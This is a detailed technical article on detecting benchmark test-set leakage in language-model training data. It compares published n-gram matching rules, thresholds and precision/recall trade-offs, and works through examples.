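# Fuzzy Matching Thresholds and Their Blind Spots in Detecting Test-Set Leakage

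## What test-set leakage is and how a check can err

Test-set leakage, or contamination, is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, in any form, in a language model's training data. A language model is a program that produces text. Its abilities come from training, in which developers adjust it to better predict each next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Most developers then train it further on smaller collections of worked problems, conversations and code. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that people use to score and compare models. An item is usually a question with a reference answer, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right.

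Benchmark authors publish their test items so that others can repeat the test, and developers collect training text from the same web. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard the risk of leakage as unavoidable. Their survey, *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, covers how benchmark designers have responded.

Leakage makes a score hard to interpret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Removing the leaked items may not give an accurate score either. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, including all 30 that were in its training data and 50 of the other 70. Its score on the clean subset, the items left after the auditor removes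 the flagged ones, is 71%. That may be the right figure. But if the leaked items happened to be the easy ones, the model might have solved them all unaided, and 80% would be fair.

A model can also be trained on a test item, and even memorise it, without answering it any differently. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, uses Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation, where the model has stored the item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer.

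### The forms leakage takes

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a survey of 50 papers by Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), defines leakage formally but leaves open how closely a training text must resemble a test item. Its definition uses a function b(x, x′), chosen by the researcher, that equals 1 when two texts count as the same item and 0 when they do not. A test item x has leaked if the training data contains a text x′ for which b(x, x′) = 1. A benchmark is partially contaminated if at least one of its items has leaked, fully contaminated if all of them have, and clean if none has. Requiring identical wording gives the lowest count of leaked items, and loosening that requirement can only raise the count, even though the model and its data stay the same.

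This invented test item has 18 words, counting numerals: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 26. The table lists training texts that resemble the item, roughly in order of distance. The last column gives the longest unbroken run of words that each text shares with it.

| Form | What the training data holds | Invented example | Longest shared run |
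|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | The item exactly as the benchmark prints it | "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many rolls are left? 26." | 18 |
| Partly quoted | A fragment of the item inside other text | "Stuck on the one where he fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. Multiply first?" | 7 |
| Reworded | The same question in other words | "Eight rolls go on each of a baker's 12 trays. Once 70 have gone, how many remain?" | 2 |
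| Translated | The same question in another language | "Ein Bäcker füllt 12 Bleche mit je 8 Brötchen und verkauft 70 Brötchen. Wie viele bleiben übrig?" | 1 |
| Same template, new numbers | The item's sentence with other values | "A baker fills 15 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 40 rolls. How many rolls are left?" | 6 |
| Different problem, same method | Another story that needs the same steps | "A theatre has 20 rows of 14 seats, and 95 people sit down. How many seats are empty?" | 2 |

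The template version shares more words with the original than the reworded version does, even though the template version has a different answer and the reworded version asks exactly the same thing. The amount of shared wording therefore does not follow the order of the rows.

A leaked problem can combine several of these forms. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on a family of open models, describes mathematics benchmark problems that appeared in candidate training data in Chinese translation. Some of the translations also asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The developers removed these problems before training.

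In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test item but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Reworded and translated copies fit this definition. They also count some problems that merely share a method with the test item, though other researchers dispute that these are leakage.

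Angulo and colleagues draw one of the boundaries by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to a verbatim, reworded or translated copy, so they class all three as direct leakage. They class a new test item on a familiar template separately, as distributional contamination, because secrecy does not prevent it. The baker with 15 trays is harder to place, because someone may have made that text by editing the benchmark item, or the benchmark's author and the training text's author may both have followed an old worksheet pattern.

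A test item's question and answer can also leak separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data holds only the question, from input-and-label contamination, where it also holds the answer. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) generally does not count the question alone, because it requires contamination to give some signal about the right answer. It does count an answer without its question when the answer is informative by itself, as a reference summary of an article is. An auditor has reason to flag either part, since a web page that quotes a question often has the answer a few lines further down, outside the matching text.

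### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors compute a score and call an item or document leaked if the score is above a threshold. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which gives each test item a contamination score from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) and uses a threshold to split the benchmark into clean and contaminated items.

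Dividing the longest shared run, in the last column of the table above, by the item's length gives a simple score of this kind. The verbatim copy scores 1, the forum post 0.39, the template version 0.33 and the reworded copy 0.11. A threshold of 0.3 flags the first three and misses the reworded copy. A threshold of 0.1 flags the reworded copy too, but it also flags the theatre problem and every other text that contains the words "how many", and it still misses the German version.

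Detectors err in two ways. A false positive is a clean item or document that the detector flags. A miss, or false negative, is a leaked item that the detector does not flag.

False positives arise when text matches for an innocent reason, such as a stock phrase or a standard instruction. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model with public training data, treats the search for leakage as an approximate substring search, in which the check looks for a test item inside each training document and tolerates small differences. Text derived from the item is hard to distinguish from noise and from the item's own source. If a reading test quotes a paragraph from an encyclopedia and the training data contains that encyclopedia, the match will be long and exact, but it is a false positive for test-set leakage because nobody copied the test. The score may still be unreliable because the model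 may have learned the answer from the encyclopedia, a problem that Angulo and colleagues list separately as derivative contamination.

Misses come from changed wording, as with the baker, or from a search that never compares the two texts in the first place.

An invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of them leaked, shows how one type of error rises as the other falls. A detector scores every item, and the auditor tries three thresholds.

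| Threshold | Leaked items flagged | Clean items flagged (false positives) | Leaked items not flagged (misses) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 160 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that leaked, which is 70 of 90 at the middle threshold. Recall is the share of leaked items that the detector flags, which is 70 of 100 in the same row. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

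Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the misses from 60 to 10 but raises the false positives from 2 to 160. Google's introductory lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising a threshold reduces both true and false positives. Reducing misses and false positives at the same time requires a score that better separates leaked items from clean ones.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged all 1,000 items would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading than the ordinary average, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right on 900 of the 1,000 items. The information-retrieval textbook that Stanford NLP hosts rejects accuracy for the same reason.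 Precision also falls when leaked texts are a tiny fraction of what the detector searches.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but false positives and misses seldom do equal harm. A developer doing decontamination, which means removing training documents that match test items before training, loses little by discarding some harmless pages and can use a low threshold. Someone who accuses a company of training on the test has to keep false positives rare. An auditor comparing the full benchmark with its clean subset has to worry about misses, because each one leaves a leaked item in the supposedly clean subset and makes the effect of leakage look smaller than it is.

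Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because an auditor can read the flagged pairs and judge them by hand. Recall also depends on the leaked items that the detector missed, which an ordinary audit never shows. To estimate it, researchers have to plant known leaks or label a sample of unflagged pairs. Checking in stages can limit recall further. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* used an automated judge only on pairs already selected by signals that need less compute, and acknowledges that this selection bounds recall. A leaked item that those signals miss never reaches the judge, whatever the judge's threshold.

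### Holding the training data, or only the model

Ravaut and colleagues divide detection into open-data methods, for auditors who have the training data, and closed-data methods, for those who do not. Outsiders usually have to use closed-data methods. Fu and colleagues found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed its training data. *Test of Time* (2025), a paper on whether the dates of questions reveal contamination, points out that the developers of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for download, but not the training data.

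An auditor who has the training data can search it by text or by embedding. Text search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens (the word pieces that a model processes). Embedding search turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. It then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Ravaut and colleagues consider embeddings more robust to paraphrase, but embedding search still needs a similarity threshold, with the same trade-off between false matches and missed leaks.

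A hit from either search is strong evidence that the test data is present, because it comes with a document that others can examine and dispute, and with the name of the dataset containing it. It does not establish that the model gained anything, for the reason Magar and Schwartz gave. A search without hits is weaker evidence, because it covers only the forms that the method can recognise and only the data that somebody searched. For example, the Nemotron developers found nearly word-for-word descriptions of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, in prompts meant for training agents, which a search of web text alone would not have covered. Published corpora may also differ from what the model was trained on because, as Fu and colleagues note, developers filter and deduplicate them before training.

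An auditor who has only the model must infer from its behaviour what it was trained on. Ravaut and colleagues call access white-box when the auditor has the weights, grey-box when the auditor sees the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and black-box when the auditor sees only the output text. Black-box access is enough for a completion test, in which the auditor gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it produces the rest. Membership inference, in the broad sense, is any judgement from a model's behaviour about whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods that go by the name use token probabilities and assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Other auditors compare a model's scores on benchmarks from before and after its training cutoff.

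These methods differ greatly in how well they can support a positive finding. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can bound the false-positive rate of membership inference on a commercial model. To treat the high probability a model assigns to a text as suspicious, an auditor must know what probability the same model would have assigned without that text in its training data, and nobody outside the company can retrain the model to find out. They accept long word-for-word reproduction as sound evidence, reasoning that a model would almost never produce it by chance.

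A negative result from a behavioural test is weak evidence that an item was not in the training data. Fu and colleagues report that models often need repeated exposure before they can recite a text, so a completion test can miss an item the model was trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues note that memorisation tests mostly depend on matching strings and are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain that a detector can return "no evidence" either because the benchmark is clean or because the audit had too little statistical power to detect contamination. For models with closed weights, Angulo and colleagues conclude that the truthful entry on a disclosure form is often "unknown".

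## Searching the training data for shared text

Most published searches of training data compare n-grams. Their settings differ, but the procedure is much the same. The auditor normalises the text, cuts it into n-grams, builds an index of the test set, scans the training data against that index, scores the matches and applies a rule to the scores.

### The procedure

Normalising text removes differences that could hide a match, such as capitalisation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, put all words in lower case, removed punctuation and split the text at spaces. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, also converted variant characters to a standard form and deleted common English words.

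A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, each starting one word after the previous one. The 18-word baker question from the previous section has six 13-grams. Deleting common words lets a search match text in which "the" was changed to "a", but it also shortens the item. Without "a", "with", "each", "and", "how" and "are", the baker question has only 12 words and therefore no 13-grams, so a search for 13-grams would miss even a word-for-word copy.

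The index is a lookup table that lists, for each n-gram in the test set, the test items that contain it. A program scans the training data by looking up each document's n-grams in the index. Benchmarks are much smaller than training corpora, so the index fits in memory and nearly all lookups find nothing.

The score is usually the number of shared n-grams divided by some total, and the choice of total matters. Suppose a 1,000-word web page quotes a 52-word test question in full. The page contains all 40 of the question's different 13-grams, so the overlap is 100% of the question. The page has 988 13-grams, so the overlap is only 4% of the page. Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared n-grams by all the distinct n-grams in either text, also gives 4%.

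Some published rules do divide by the document or by both texts together. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on predicting text by looking up n-grams in a large corpus, used a tool called the Big Friendly Filter. By default, the filter discards a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams are in the evaluation set, so it would keep the 1,000-word page with the quoted question. The rule suited the paper's test data, which were whole documents held out from an open corpus called the Pile. The filter discarded about 730,000 of the 931 million documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, and 84% of the discarded documents came from RedPajama's GitHub code.

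*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) studied models that look up documents while answering. It discarded a retrieved document if its 13-gram Jaccard similarity with the question was at least 80%. For tests of how well a model predicts running text, it used a stricter rule and discarded any document that shared even one 13-gram with the answer.

### Phrases that match by accident

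Many test items contain wording that also appears on thousands of harmless pages. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, gives examples such as "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a set of multiple-choice options with the punctuation removed. If that string stays in the index, every exam paper with the same options looks like a leak. Microsoft's developers therefore collected 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training set, and tried not to remove text just because it contained them.

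The MixtureVitae developers used search patterns to filter out exam instructions, boilerplate and formatting remnants. They also deleted from the index every 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's training split, the part that developers may train on. This split often shares instructions, templates and source passages with the test split, which is used for scoring. A 13-gram found in both can enter a model's training data legitimately, so finding it there is not evidence that the test split leaked. The deletion left an index of text unique to the test split, but it also removed any test question whose wording occurs in full in the training split.

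Brown and colleagues instead ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents, because they found on inspection that most of these were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate or similar content. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, a manual page for data-cleaning software, gives the same default settings, with n-grams of up to 13 words and a limit of 10 matches. But if fifty websites copy a test question, each of its 13-grams matches more than 10 documents, so the filter ignores them as common phrases and keeps all fifty copies.

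### The published rules

Singh and colleagues call it "surprisingly difficult" to define precisely when a test item counts as contaminated, and developers have chosen very different rules.

GPT-3's developers used n-grams twice, for different purposes. Before training, they filtered the training data by searching it for any 13-gram from the test and development sets. The filter removed each match and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces. They discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and the entire document if it had split into more than 10 pieces. An earlier version of the filter deleted the whole document after one match, so a long document such as a book could be lost to a false positive, for example because a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it.

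The developers later searched the training data for test items that were still in it. For each benchmark, they set the n-gram length n to the 5th percentile of item length in words. The minimum n was 8 on natural text, because shorter runs matched by accident, and the maximum was 13, to save computation. They called an item dirty if it shared an n-gram with any training document. They also found that a bug had made the training filter fail on long documents such as books, but retraining the model on a corrected dataset would have cost too much.

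For PaLM in 2022, Google required more than a single match, counting an item as contaminated only if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each item, and flagged the item if any of them occurred in the training data. For Llama 2, also in 2023, Meta searched for long runs of tokens that an item shared with the training data, allowing a few substitutions within a run. It called an item dirty if such runs covered at least 80% of its tokens.

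*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) says n-gram overlap is popular because it is simple and fast, but warns that a small difference in wording can cause a miss. Recent developers have mostly kept the method and changed its parameters. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a sliding window of 8 tokens and flags a test item if more than 50% of its tokens align with a passage in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) gives separate rules for short and long test items. The table compares these rules and includes Decon, the search tool that the Olmo 3 developers wrote.

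| Rule | Year | Unit and length | Condition | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, training filter | 2020 | 13 words | Any match, unless the 13-gram matches more than 10 training documents | The surrounding text |
| GPT-3, later analysis | 2020 | 8 to 13 words, set per benchmark | Any match | Test item |
| PaLM | 2022 | 8-gram | At least 70% of the item's 8-grams | Test item |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 50 characters | Any of three random strings from the item | Test item |
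| Llama 2 | 2023 | Long token runs, a few substitutions allowed | Runs cover at least 80% of the item's tokens | Test item |
| Big Friendly Filter, default (used in *Infini-gram*) | 2024 | 13-gram | At least 80% of the document's 13-grams | Document |
| Retrieval datastore | 2024 | 13 words | Jaccard similarity of at least 80% with the question | Retrieved document |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 13-gram and 7-gram | A 13-gram match outside the allowed list, or enough 7-gram matches | Training text |
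| FoundationAI security model | 2025 | 8 tokens | More than 50% of the item's tokens | Test item |
| Claude Opus 4.5, short items | 2025 | Exact question-answer pair | Five or more pairs | Document |
| Claude Opus 4.5, long items | 2025 | 20 tokens | More than 40% overlap with any evaluation | Document |
| Olmo 3, Decon | 2025 | 13-gram | Weighted score above a threshold | Document |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable, even between rules with the same n, because they serve two different uses. A developer cleaning data wants to know which documents to discard, while an auditor checking a score wants to know which test items to set aside.

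Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination procedures that developers had disclosed for nine model releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, the Allen Institute for AI, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen. Every named method is lexical, so it compares wording and ignores meaning. Of the six releases that report an n-gram length, four use 13, DeepSeek-R1 uses 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 uses 20. Spiesberger and colleagues see no consensus among them. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but does not name the method. Newer releases from these developers either do not describe decontamination or refer back to older reports.

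The survey covers the best-known releases, but other developers have disclosed additional methods. The FoundationAI report describes an embedding search after the n-gram stage, and the Nemotron 3.5 developers used an automated judge.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic applied three automatic filters to the training data for Claude Opus 4.5. The first removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from evaluations. It was meant for multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, whose items are short enough for people to copy whole. This filter would keep a page with four exact pairs.

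Anthropic reasoned that a training document seldom contains the whole of a longer test item. It therefore compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens (a 20-gram) in the training documents with those in the evaluations, and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap with any evaluation. The system card does not state whether the 40% refers to the document's 20-grams or the evaluation's. The difference matters for a long page that quotes one test item, such as the 1,000-word page above.

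The remaining filter looked for canary strings, which are distinctive strings that benchmark authors embed in their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. A canary is easy to detect, but it works only if whoever copies the test copies the canary too.

Staff then searched the filtered data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks. They found low levels of contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, remained in the data, along with official solutions and model-written answers. Anthropic explains that the filters can miss a document because of differences in formatting.

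An earlier hint of this came from Claude Opus 4.5's answer to one AIME problem. The model derived the fraction 27903/32768. The required answer was the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 60,671 for that fraction. The model wrote 237, which is correct but does not follow from its working. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation.

### Olmo 3's Decon

Decon divides a test item into up to three parts: a question, an answer, and a passage that the question is about. Its index covers every benchmark in the developers' evaluation suite, including training splits, because the developers had used some of those for scoring.

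To save time, Decon looks up only a sample of the n-grams in a training document, taken at regular intervals. When a sampled n-gram is in the index, Decon starts a cluster, which consists of a stretch of the document and a list of the test items that contain that n-gram. It then moves outward in both directions and checks at each step which listed items still match. An item drops off the list after 11 misses, so a few insertions, deletions or edits do not end the search. The cluster is complete when the list is empty or the document ends. Some n-grams are so common in benchmarks that a match seldom leads to a real leak, so Decon does not start clusters from them.

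Decon next calculates how much of the question the cluster contains:

overlap = total weight of the question's n-grams found in the cluster ÷ total weight of all the question's n-grams

Weighting each n-gram by its inverse document frequency makes rarer n-grams count more. Suppose a question has ten n-grams, four from a stock instruction with weight 1 each and six distinctive ones with weight 5 each. A page that shares only the instruction has an unweighted overlap of 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40, and a weighted overlap of 4 ÷ 34, or 0.12.

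If the question's overlap is high enough, Decon looks for the answer and the passage near the cluster and combines the parts into one score. In an item with all three, the question counts for 0.7 of the score, the answer for 0.2 and the passage for 0.1. Without a passage, the question counts for 0.75 and the answer for 0.25. The passage counts for little because it often comes from a public source.

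A match on a short question is weaker evidence than a match on a long one, so Decon shifts weight away from questions with fewer than 20 distinct n-grams. It multiplies the question's weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20, where N is the number of distinct n-grams, and adds the weight it removes to the other parts. For a question with 10 n-grams and a long answer, the question's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.56 and the answer's rises from 0.25 to 0.44. If a document matches 90% of that question, its score is 0.94 when the full answer follows and 0.51 when none of it does. Decon also lowers the scores of short items unless they match perfectly. It then compares the result with a threshold that the developers tuned by reading many matches.

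Even with this design, a preprocessing fault kept the first version from decontaminating against SQuAD v2, a reading test. The first version also mishandled DROP, which asks short questions about long passages. The developers fixed both problems by scoring the question, answer and passage separately. They also reduced false positives on multiple-choice tests by matching the full text of the answers instead of only the letters A to D.

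The developers concentrated on midtraining, a late stage that uses about 100 billion tokens, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. Spiesberger and colleagues later found exact copies of test puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which comes after midtraining.

*FLUX* (2026), a paper on another training corpus, reports a Decon search of about 62 million documents for test items from nine benchmarks. Decon flagged 243 documents, which matched 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. The developers removed these documents and described the resulting data as free of contamination, but the search shows only that Decon found no other exact or nearly exact copies of items from those nine benchmarks.

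### One question under four rules

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has a question about a woman who sells duck eggs. Its 52 words are as follows.

| Words | Text |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. |
| 8–15 | She eats three for breakfast every morning and |
| 16–24 | bakes muffins for her friends every day with four. |
| 25–33 | She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily |
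| 34–39 | for $2 per fresh duck egg. |
| 40–52 | How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market? |

Suppose a web page contains this question with only words 16 to 24 changed, to "uses four to bake muffins for her friends". The answer is still 18 dollars. The page shares 15 consecutive words with the original before the change and 28 after it. A run of r words contains r − n + 1 n-grams, or none if it is shorter than n.

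| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: any 13-gram | 3 shared before the change, 16 after it | Flagged |
| GPT-4: any of three random 50-character strings | 82 of the 172 possible strings lie wholly in unchanged text | Flagged in about 86% of random draws |
| PaLM: at least 70% of 8-grams | 8 + 21 = 29 of 45, or 64% | Not flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.5: more than 40% of 20-grams | 0 + 9 = 9 of 33, or 27% | Not flagged |

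Anthropic's rule counts tokens, which include punctuation marks. If every punctuation mark is one token, the share rises to 15 of 41, or 37%, still below the threshold.

PaLM's rule misses the page even though 43 of the question's 52 words, or 83%, lie in the two shared runs. The nine changed words in the middle break every 8-gram that contains any of them, including those that begin or end in unchanged text, so 16 of 45 fail to match. A rule that counts covered tokens, like FoundationAI's, would flag the page because only the changed words count as unmatched.

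The position of a change matters as much as its size. If the page keeps the muffin clause but its whole final sentence is rewritten, 13 words change instead of nine, but the first 39 words still match in one unbroken run. That run contains 32 of the 45 8-grams (71%) and 20 of the 33 20-grams (61%), so both PaLM's rule and Anthropic's would flag the page.

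## Choosing the match length and the threshold

Only two of the four rules flagged the page with the edited duck-egg question. Counting the shared words more carefully would not show which two were right, so Singh and colleagues look at benchmark scores instead. A leak distorts a score only if it helped the model. They therefore prefer rules that flag the items on which the model does better than on the others.

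### Estimated performance gain

Their measure, the estimated performance gain, is the model's score on the full benchmark minus its score on the clean subset. A model that scores 60% overall and 54% on the clean subset has an estimated gain of 6 points. This estimate applies only to that model, matching rule and threshold.

Because a small clean subset gives a noisy score, they also compute a z-score, which compares the gain with the movement that chance alone would cause:

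z = estimated performance gain ÷ (σ ÷ √N)

N is the number of items in the clean subset, and σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark. If each item is scored either right or wrong, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of items the model gets right. By convention, a z above about 2 counts as significant.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 items correctly, so that σ is 0.49, and an auditor tries three thresholds (all numbers invented).

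| Threshold | Items flagged | Right among flagged | Right in the clean subset | Estimated gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 582 of 980 (59.4%) | 0.6 points | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 225 | 375 of 700 (53.6%) | 6.4 points | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 700 | 440 | 160 of 300 (53.3%) | 6.7 points | 2.4 |

The lowest threshold gives the largest gain, but 0.1 is better by z-score. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02 flags 400 more items, and the model gets 215 of them (54%) right. That is about the same accuracy as on the clean subset, so by this standard the additional items are false positives.

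The z-score is less reliable in the first row. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 18 or more of 20 randomly chosen items right about once in 280 tries, so something sets those 20 items apart. The formula gives 0.4 because it treats the clean subset as an independent sample, although it contains 980 of the full set's 1,000 items. A low z at a high threshold therefore shows that the flagged items hardly change the overall score, but the model may still have gained on them.

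Singh and colleagues also plot the gain against the share of the benchmark flagged as the threshold falls, and call this the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM). A rising line means the newly flagged items are ones the model does well on, while a falling line means the rule is adding false positives.

### Four ways of scoring a match

Singh and colleagues applied this to seven models whose training data they could search: four sizes of Meta's Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three of Pythia, an open research family trained on the Pile. They used 13 benchmarks and four scores:

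- N-gram match, the score used for PaLM, is the share of the item's n-grams that occur in the training data.
- Token match is the share of the item's tokens that lie inside any matching n-gram.
- Token extend, from Llama 2, grows each match in both directions, can tolerate a few substituted tokens, and adds up all the runs.
- Longest match, their own addition, works like token extend but counts only the longest run.

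The scores differ most when an item's matches come from several places. In the table, an invented 40-token item has 24 matching tokens, either in one run or in three runs of 8 from unrelated documents. For each score, the last column gives the number of model-benchmark pairs, out of 91, with a significant gain.

| Score (n = 8) | One run of 24 | Three runs of 8 | Pairs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
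| N-gram match | 0.52 | 0.09 | 37 |
| Token match | 0.60 | 0.60 | 36 |
| Token extend | 0.60 | 0.60 | 33 |
| Longest match | 0.60 | 0.20 | 54 |

Longest match was the only score that showed a significant gain on GSM8K, the MATH competition problems, or the short programming tasks of MBPP. But the other scores ordered the items better on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a short scene, and to a lesser degree on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks. In both tests, evaluators compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, and Singh and colleagues suspect that any familiar fragment in the right answer can raise its probability.

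Three benchmarks showed no significant gain with any score. In two of them, COPA and SIQA, up to about half of the items had matches in the training data, but the models did no better on those items.

### Match length, frequency and substitutions

Singh and colleagues tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, n-grams longer than 8 tokens missed items on which the models had gained. For PIQA and the largest Llama model, 67.9% of items had a non-zero n-gram score at n = 8, compared with 33.8% at n = 10. Including the additional matches at n = 8 raised the estimated gain above the maximum of about 4 points found with longer n-grams, whereas accidental matches would have lowered it.

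These lengths are in tokens. Since a word often takes more than one token, GPT-3's 13-word rule requires a longer match than the 13-token setting in this comparison. The best of the four lengths tested was 8, which was also the shortest, so a shorter match might have done better.

They also varied the minimum number of occurrences an n-gram needed in the training data to be counted, from 1 to 100. Requiring more than one occurrence either made no difference or missed more items with a real gain, even in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens. They did not test a maximum, such as the one in GPT-3's training filter, which ignored 13-grams that matched more than 10 documents.

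Raising the number of substituted tokens allowed in a match from 0 to 5 increased the scores but left the items in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.978 and 0.997 (1 would mean an identical order). An auditor who raised the threshold accordingly would flag nearly the same items. An inserted or deleted word still ends a match, so the finding does not apply to tools such as Decon that tolerate insertions.

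### The best thresholds

For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest z-score. The table gives the range across model sizes, using whichever score worked best on each benchmark. "None" means no threshold gave a significant gain.

| Benchmark | Content | Llama 1 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning tasks | 0.05–0.06 | 0.04–0.06 |
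| MBPP | Short programs | 0.08 | None |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.08–0.09 | 0.09–0.12 |
| HumanEval | Programming functions | 0.10–0.11 | 0.10–0.12 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.10–0.12 | None |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.13 | 0.11–0.16 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.18–0.22 (three of four sizes) | None |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.13–0.23 | 0.33–0.35 |
| HellaSwag | Endings of short scenes | 0.24–0.26 | 0.17–0.20 |
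| Natural Questions | Queries typed into Google | 0.40 (7B only) | 0.35 (12B only) |

Six of the ten benchmarks have best thresholds near 0.1 or below, far below the 70% and 80% in the rules for PaLM and Llama 2. For a short item, a threshold of 0.1 flags any match at all, since a single 8-token match in a 60-token GSM8K question gives a longest-match score of 0.13. The best threshold varies much more between benchmarks (a standard deviation of 0.1) than between models on the same benchmark (0.02), so an auditor cannot safely reuse a threshold from another benchmark.

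At these thresholds, the estimated gains for the 65-billion-parameter Llama model are 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The estimated gains for the Pythia models are roughly 2 to 8 points. Meta had used a threshold of 80% for Llama 2 and estimated a gain of between 0.9 and 1.8 points on HellaSwag and MMLU. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers have underestimated the effect of leakage because their rules miss too many items.

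### Matches that are not leaks

A low threshold lets in accidental matches. Math word problems are especially prone to them because they set their scenes in ordinary prose. Singh and colleagues give "a mosaic with chips of" as an example of a fragment that can match unrelated text. This is why the best threshold on GSM8K is above zero.

Some short matches seem to matter. One GSM8K question asks about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. Its longest match in the Llama data was a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles, which gave a score of 0.115. Only the two larger of the four Llama models answered correctly. Singh and colleagues think this match is a true positive, although one question cannot establish that.

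Stock answer options, like those in the Phi-4 example, also cause accidental matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* shows two MMLU questions about group theory that make different claims but both end with the options "A. True, True B. False, False C. True, False D. False, True". Without punctuation, the options are 12 words long, so a search for 8-word matches links the two questions, but a search for 13-word matches does not. If both pages also print "Answer" after the last option, the 13-word search links them too.

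A threshold on the longest match does not help here. One of the questions has 40 words including its options, so the shared run scores 0.30, well above the best thresholds for MMLU. Searching for the question without its options avoids the problem.

*Tmax* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in a computer terminal, keeps the 13-token match because a larger n gives fewer spurious matches. This is compatible with the case for n = 8, since the two rules use n differently. *Tmax* flags a task after any single match, so the match length is its only protection against accidental matches. Singh and colleagues use a short n to find candidates and then apply a threshold to the score.

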